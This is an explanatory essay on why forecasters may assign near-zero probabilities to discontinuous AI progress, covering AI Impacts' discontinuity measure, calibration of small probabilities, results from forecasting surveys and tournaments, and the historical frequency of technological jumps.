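# Why forecasters assign near-zero probabilities to discontinuous AI progress and how to correct it

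## What counts as discontinuous progress and as a near-zero forecast

Discontinuous progress is an abrupt advance that puts some measure of a technology many years ahead of its past trend. Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI will advance this way as it approaches or passes human-level ability. The answer affects how much warning governments, companies and safety researchers would get. Much of the evidence consists of people's stated probabilities, and one complaint is that skilled forecasters wrongly assign sudden change a probability at or near zero.

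That complaint is an empirical claim that needs testing. The forecasters may have given higher numbers than their critics suppose, or given low numbers for something other than a jump. A very low number may also be correct. A near-zero forecast means a stated probability of about 2% or less. This includes exactly zero, which rules the event out, whereas a forecast of 1% means expecting it about once in a hundred such cases.

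### Measuring a jump

The most developed measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search through the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies for sudden advances. It expresses the size of an advance in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units amounts to 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. In general:

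discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress as a moderate discontinuity and 100 years or more as a large one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier data formed a clear trend and the new point plainly departs from it. When the data are sparse or erratic, a point can fall far from the best-guess line without being surprising. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, catching up does not count. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* states that if a field stalls for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

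For a measure that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses doublings. If something doubles every year, an eightfold gain in one year is three years of progress in one, a discontinuity of two years. The ten-year threshold is therefore very hard to meet in AI, where the usual measures grow quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a task takes a human expert if a model can complete it about half the time. Cotra (2026) estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Ten years at that pace is about 17 to 19 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A single new model would have to raise the record from tasks of an hour to tasks of about fifty working years. A person who expects AI to transform the world economy within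 a few years could therefore, without contradiction, give a very low probability to a moderate discontinuity in time horizon.

The measure also leaves much to judgment. AI Impacts lists eight ways to track progress in cotton gins alone, from pounds per worker to injuries, and a jump in one need not appear in another. Its researchers judged by eye whether past progress looked like a straight line or an exponential, and when growth sped up they generally began a new trend at the third point. The choice of curve can change the result. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities against straight or exponential trends but none against a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever steeper toward a fixed date. A forecaster asked about a "discontinuity" without a specified measure and past trend therefore has to choose both before giving a probability.

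### Four claims that sound alike

People often use terms such as "sudden progress" for four different claims without distinguishing them. The measure that stood at 600 and rose by two a year can show how they differ.

**Progress is faster than expected** when it beats a forecast, which can happen without any change in the trend. If someone predicted that a measure would slow to one unit a year and it kept rising by two, progress beat the forecast but stayed on trend. For example, in January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached an estimated 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Yet by the AI Impacts formula, going from five hours to 12 in the two and a half months between models is only about half a year ahead of the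 old trend. The 95% interval on the 12-hour estimate was also wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

**A steepening trend** is a change of slope. If the measure begins to rise by four units a year instead of two, it stands at 620 after five years instead of 610, with no single advance that stands out. AI has gone through at least one such change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures had accelerated and the fourth had not. The best description of the acceleration was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one two to three times steeper for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The change may be less general than it looks, because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming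 and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically.

Epoch AI also found a one-off step up when reasoning models arrived, so the two trend lines do not quite meet. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. Non-reasoning models had been gaining six points a year, and at that rate the rise would have taken 1.1 years. It took a little under three months, so the formula gives a discontinuity of about 0.9 years. Given the uncertainty in the o1-mini score, the discontinuity could be anywhere from about a quarter of a year to a little over one year, still far short of ten years. The arrival of reasoning models had a larger effect on the rate of progress, which rose from six to 14 points a year.

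A change of slope takes time to detect. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a doubling in the pace of progress became detectable about three months after it began. Another such change may be under way. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

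**A fast but continuous takeoff** takes AI quickly from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, without a break from the trend. Suppose the yearly gain in the example doubles every year, from two units to four, then eight. The measure passes 800 in the seventh year, when it gains 128 units, as the previous six years would lead one to expect. Someone who still expected two units a year would record a 63-year discontinuity, so the result depends heavily on the choice of trend. The usual proposed mechanism is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten described a model of this by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. The model ties AI ability to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for improvements in algorithms. It estimated about three years between AI that could do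 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with AI far better than humans following within another year. The blog compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still very steep.

The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff mislead newcomers. Under Paul Christiano's definition, which AI Impacts tested against economic history, a takeoff is "slow" if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Four years of 19% growth followed by a year of 100% growth would therefore count as slow. A fast takeoff doesn't need a jump at any stage. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to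 slow the process. On their view, as summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

**A true jump** is the invention that takes the measure from 600 to 800 in one step. For AI, the usual candidate is a new method so much better than existing ones that curves drawn from past computing power stop being informative. A jump does not guarantee a fast takeoff. If the measure leaps to 800 and then goes back to gaining two units a year, the next 200 units take a century. The French AI safety centre CeSIA therefore treats speed and continuity as separate properties, allowing for both a slow takeoff with jumps and a fast one without them.

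Whether progress counts as a steep climb or a jump depends partly on how often someone measures it. Suppose a laboratory works for a year at ten times the old pace and releases nothing. Its staff, who test models every month, see a steep climb, while the public sees ten years of progress arrive in one, a nine-year discontinuity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that proponents of a rapid takeoff expect much of it to happen inside laboratories, before wide economic use. Staff and outsiders could therefore disagree about whether AI had jumped, and both be right about their own data.

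### Judging a probability

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 5% of the events they give a 5% chance happen. A single forecast can rarely show whether someone is calibrated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. This was a reason to re-examine the model, which they did, but events given a well-calibrated 4% chance still happen about one time in 25.

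Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a chosen set of comparable cases, and then adjust for what is special about the current case. The choice of set matters a great deal for AI because all past technologies, all software and all periods of rapid investment would give different rates. The two standard rules for scoring forecasts are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and its penalty grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Superforecasters are generalists whom forecasting tournament organisers have selected for a record of high accuracy. Their opinion on AI carries weight because of that record, so it matters what the record can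 show about very small probabilities.

A forecaster's record on near-zero forecasts can show rather little about how accurate the probabilities were. If n independent events each have probability p, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a forecaster who has given 1% to each of 100 independent events, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, if 1% is the true rate. If the true rate is 3%, the forecaster has understated the risk by a factor of three, but there is still a 5% chance that none of the events happens. An examiner can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see three or more of the 100 events happen about 8% of the time and look careless.

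The problem grows for smaller probabilities. Someone who says 0.1% a hundred times when the true rate is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. A threefold error, such as saying 1% when the true rate is 3%, is much easier to detect in the middle of the scale. A forecaster who says 20% when the true rate is 60% should expect 20 events in 100 forecasts but will see about 60, too large a gap to attribute to luck. Reliably telling a true rate of 1% from one of 3% takes several hundred forecasts. In 500 forecasts of 1%, a forecaster would see fewer than ten events about 97% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and ten or more about 93% of the time if it were 3%. Few people have made 500 independent forecasts of 1% on any subject, let alone on AI.

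Assuming the questions are independent is also optimistic. A hundred questions about AI in the same year may all depend on whether research speeds up. In the extreme case where they all have the same outcome, they amount to one question, and a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 3% will appear accurate 97% of the time.

A good score on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is right about extreme events, because two views of the world can agree about ordinary events and differ enormously about extreme ones. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed model, puts about 96% of values within two standard deviations of the average, compared with about 95% for the normal curve. But the normal curve puts only one value in 3.5 million more than five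 standard deviations above the average, while the t distribution puts about one in 600 there. Forecasters who disagreed about which of the two described AI progress could have similar scores for years.

A small probability also needs a stated time period. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century if the years are independent. People who average the yearly figures instead of compounding them get 1% for the whole century. AI forecasts cover shorter periods, but the effect is still large. A 2% yearly chance, which is near zero by the definition above, compounds in the same way to 18% over a decade.

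The same study is one of the few to score forecasts over as long as 25 years. Its questions concerned national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted events that were rare but not too rare, so they left out any variable with a base rate of change below 5% over the 25 years. The study therefore does not test forecasts of events rare enough to warrant a near-zero probability.

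## What forecasters have said about fast AI progress and how it turned out

Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters and AI experts for probabilities on many questions about fast AI progress. Most of the questions are about the pace of progress, particular milestones or effects on society. Few are about the size of a single advance, so the evidence on how forecasters view discontinuous jumps is largely indirect. Forecasters have given near-zero probabilities mostly to AI catastrophes and the early arrival of human-level AI, and noticeably higher probabilities to an acceleration of AI progress.

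### Forecasts of an acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how likely a large acceleration in AI progress was. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in technical AI research or AI forecasting. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

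Neither figure is near zero, but each limits the probability the same forecaster could consistently give to a jump. An advance ten years ahead of trend, which AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity, would fit more than six years of progress into two, so it would also count as the acceleration they were asked about. To be consistent, the median superforecaster had to give a ten-year jump in effective compute before 2029 a probability of 8% or less, and the median expert 20% or less. Both could have given far lower probabilities, because two years at triple speed would put AI only four years ahead of its old trend. Someone could easily give that 8% and a ten-year jump 0.5%.

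Much of the gap between the groups came from different views of when AI would be able to do research. When METR asked participants to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Supposing that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, changed the forecasts little because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. When participants supposed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

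The superforecasters gave near-zero probabilities when METR and the institute asked about the consequences of AI progress. The questions covered four extreme societal events, which involved world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year or disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the superforecasters' stayed small. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and they thought physical limits and human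 intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes.

A very low probability is easy to defend for a doubling of world energy consumption in a year. That would mean adding as much supply in twelve months as the world has now, and better software can't do that without mines, factories and power lines. The argument is weaker for a disaster on COVID's scale, which needs no new infrastructure.

All of these medians are fragile because they come from only 18 participants, who disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions. METR also found signs that some participants had misunderstood the acceleration question. That question remains open until the end of 2028. METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is a step towards a threefold acceleration, but it covers one company and much less than two years.

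### Researchers and the LEAP panel

AI researchers as a profession don't dismiss explosive progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. They asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

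Interviews give a better view of the reasons behind such answers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement in AI, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

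Both groups had reasons not to say exactly what they thought. One academic told Field and colleagues that raising such scenarios at a university risks ridicule, and sceptics pointed out that companies have an incentive to impress investors. The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. The study is useful for seeing what the arguments are, but it can't show how common each view is.

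The main source of probabilities from a larger group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. An early question described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds, and autonomous researchers shorten years of work to months or less. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description when the time came, and 28% to choose "slow". This is a forecast of other people's future opinions, so it isn't quite a probability of rapid progress, but it shows that the average expert did not dismiss the possibility.

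The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The eight experts in the METR pilot had given more than 18% to each of their extreme events. The events and dates differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but superforecasters are clearly not the only people who give extreme outcomes very low probabilities. Expert forecasts also depend heavily on who counts as an expert. The pilot recruited people who think about AI forecasting, while LEAP sought out prominent scientists, economists and policy researchers whom governments would be likely to consult.

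Superforecasters have moved towards the experts, and on some questions past them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares a panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with its answers from April and May 2026. One question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

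### The 2022 tournament

The longest test of forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and some experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

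| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

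Among the tournament's resolved AI questions, the Olympiad forecast is the closest to a near-zero forecast that failed. A single miss doesn't prove that the number was unreasonable, but it favours the experts, who had given the event 3.7 times as much probability. The four outcomes together also favour the experts, but by much less than the odds of about 65 to 1 that come from multiplying the ratios. That calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on how fast language models improved.

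The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast nearly the same event. Christiano expects AI to develop fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky has long argued that a sudden takeoff is likely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a probability of about 8% that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 Olympiad, and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. The gold medal therefore counts in Yudkowsky's favour by about two to one, which is too little to settle a long argument about takeoff. Expecting gradual progress did not stop Christiano from taking an early gold medal seriously. His probability was close to the XPT experts' and more than three times the superforecasters'.

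Forecasters in the tournament also made large errors in the other direction, overestimating progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Raising every forecast of technological progress would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate forecasts worse.

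Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, since giving low probabilities to change worked well on those questions. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. These results cover a mixture of subjects, so they don't show that extending trends from 2022 would have predicted the four AI outcomes.

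The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about the risks of the coming century. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This is a clearer case of a near-zero forecast about fast AI progress, and the question is one of the next to resolve. Many of the superforecasters' later answers in LEAP come from different people and use different definitions, so they don't show whether the original participants would still say 1%.

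### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more.

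On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey began to close, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly from the survey to the end of 2030, only about 5% would fall before the announcement. Their implied probability of a proof by then should be somewhat higher, because many panelists thought the question also depended on a slow prize committee.

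The question's rules make the forecasts harder to score. According to Murphy and colleagues, the Clay institute must credibly report that a solution exists and that it came from AI or from people who testify that AI helped substantially. Most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of the verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also says that rigorous human understanding is still a long way off, and defends the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluations. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

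In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the two-year wait meant someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040, so his 2% didn't reflect a belief that AI progress was slow. If the question can't resolve until the prize procedure is complete, the 2% will be scored as an excellent forecast even though AI proved the hypothesis in 2026. If the Clay institute's recognition of a solution is enough, it could be scored as a bad miss.

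Other forecasters gave low numbers because they doubted that AI could do the mathematics, and those reasons have held up less well. LEAP quotes panelists who argued that the problems needed new concepts and that existing kinds of AI could only apply known techniques. Many also relied on the base rate of one solution to seven problems in 25 years, which came from a period when AI could contribute almost nothing. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored or discounted it. The panelists who took the underlying progress seriously came closer, although it was reasonable to be sceptical of a company's claims about its own technology.

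### Forecasts over a year or less

Forecasters have done considerably better over short periods when they had recent scores to work from. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

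| Benchmark | Score at the start of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts' reference score = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

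Two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where the result exceeded the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI suspected that they had failed to extend the existing trend and had expected companies to hide high scores that might attract scrutiny. Respondents could also give ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the result, and about 81% of those ranges across the five benchmarks contained it. Five outcomes from a single year are too few to establish that the forecasters were well calibrated, but these results don't suggest that they habitually ruled out rapid progress.

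Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the gap was small enough to be chance. Respondents' forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate than their benchmark forecasts. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

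LEAP's panelists made a larger error on programming. At the end of 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. But a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where each of the previous leaders had solved one. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

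The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon was closer. The question used a stricter threshold of 80% success instead of 50%, and the record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Almost all the progress that the median panelist had expected to take more than eight months had appeared within three weeks.

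The panelists had roughly extended the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies about 1.7 doublings a year, close to the pace Cotra estimated for 2019 to 2025. The new model was not a jump in AI Impacts' sense either, because it raised the record by one doubling, or about seven months of progress at the old pace, before subtracting the time since the previous record. In the same update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Further comparisons will therefore be difficult, since accelerations and jumps are hard to detect with a measure near its ceiling.

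Many of the better forecasting records on AI seem to come from extending trends. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some forecasters predicted AI capabilities well by taking exponential trends seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. The same people did worse on politics and culture. This fits the AI Digest results, where forecasts of benchmark scores were good and those of revenue and public opinion were poorer. The method also seems limited, since it works well only while trends continue and cannot predict a jump.

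### Missed jumps or underestimated trends

Most of the misses seem to have come from forecasters underestimating how steep a trend was. In July 2024, a year before the Olympiad gold, two Google DeepMind systems scored one point short of it. No single leap produced the gold, though it would have surprised an observer who had only the 2022 results. Forecasters also got the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY wrong, but underestimating the slope is enough to explain those errors. The AI companies' revenue followed a trend that grew steeper.

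Progress on the FrontierMath benchmark is a better candidate for a jump. Within about a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to around 25%. This could not qualify as a robust discontinuity under AI Impacts' method because there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with. o3 arrived in the middle of the AI Digest survey, which had asked for forecasts of the best score at the end of 2025. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median of 40% was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

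The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. A proof either exists or doesn't, so even steady improvement in an AI's mathematical ability would produce a sudden event once the AI could find the proof. To judge whether the ability itself jumped, we would need a measure of how hard a problem AI could solve, with enough earlier results to establish a trend, and LEAP's question had no such measure. Its 20% forecast was too low in hindsight, but it was ten times the threshold for a near-zero forecast, and we can't tell from it whether the panelists had underestimated a trend or overlooked the possibility of a jump.

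The complaint about near-zero forecasts therefore fits some groups and questions much better than others. Superforecasters gave near-zero probabilities to AGI by 2030 in the XPT and to extreme societal events in the METR pilot, and LEAP's experts gave them to AI catastrophe. None of those forecasts has failed so far. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad, just above the near-zero threshold, did fail, and the most likely explanation is that they underestimated a trend. Their median forecast for a threefold acceleration, the question most closely related to takeoff speed, was higher, at 8%.

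## How often technologies have jumped and why AI might differ

It is hard to judge a probability for a jump in AI without knowing how often other technologies have jumped. The main evidence is AI Impacts' search through the history of technology, which suggests that jumps of a century or more of progress have happened but are rare. Whether to expect AI to follow that record is disputed, and the dispute is largely about what happens when AI does AI research.

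### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some from its own researchers and some from members of the public answering a bounty. The researchers found usable historical data for 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to the price of books. Twenty of the trends contained at least one advance of ten years or more. There were 88 such advances altogether, but AI Impacts judged only 20 of them to be robust because most came from patchy data.

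Fourteen of the robust jumps exceeded a century of progress. These jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) and came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, Germany's Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

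Nuclear weapons made the largest of these jumps in a technology that people had been improving for centuries. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. Yet they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The first telegraph cable's advance was also uneven. It carried short messages at a speed 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

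Some famous advances in AI don't appear on the list. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to adopt deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, although that trend covered only two years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump, and the most striking point, in 2008, was about four years ahead of the trend. These were the only two AI trends in the collection, too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

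Discontinuities seem to be more common in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in trends that track how well a product does its main job. The sixteen single-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones. The six trends in main-job performance averaged 0.3, and none had a jump equal to a century or more of progress. If those six had been as likely to contain a jump that large as the other trends, there would have been only about a 2% chance of finding none. But the researchers sorted the trends after collecting them, so the pattern is suggestive but untested. If it holds, AI's overall usefulness is more likely to progress smoothly, though narrower skills could still jump.

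Several of the jumps also came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster throughout the 1900s and 1910s, but they could not set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to get across. When that happened in 1919, the plane was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Anyone following aircraft speed and range separately could have seen the jump coming. AI could follow a similar pattern if its research skills improve steadily but have little effect until it can finish a whole project without help.

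### From the record to a probability

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its trends probably contain more of them than an arbitrary set of technologies would. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

The 32% figure is of little direct use in forecasting because it covers whole recorded histories, some of them thousands of years long. The chance of a jump in the next decade depends on the annual rate and on how many measures are counted. The average rate was 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, for one measure and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, for twenty independent measures.

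The historical data also give a rate per new data point. On average, 1.4% of new points in a trend were large robust jumps. If a measure of AI gets ten new records a year, the chance of at least one such jump is 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13% a year. The table extends each rate to ten years for a single measure.

| Unit | Rate of large robust jumps | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All years of all trends pooled | about 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
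| Average of the trends' own yearly rates | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| New records, at ten records a year | 1.4% a record | 76% |

The pooled rate is low because a few trends with thousands of years of poor early data dominate it. Averaging the trends' own rates avoids this problem but still assumes that jumps are as frequent in a slow field as in a busy one. A rate per record assumes that every new record is equally likely to be a jump, however soon it follows the last one, which is hard to believe for AI. The yearly and per-record averages agree only if a trend gets a new record about every 14 years, whereas a measure with ten records a year gets one about every five weeks. To land a century ahead of trend after five weeks, a model would have to make about a thousand times the usual gain.

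A compromise is to count years of progress instead of calendar years. If AI progresses as much in the next ten years as it would have in thirty at its old rate, the chance of a large jump in one measure is about 3%. This seems more sensible than either extreme, though the historical data don't show that jumps scale with progress in this way.

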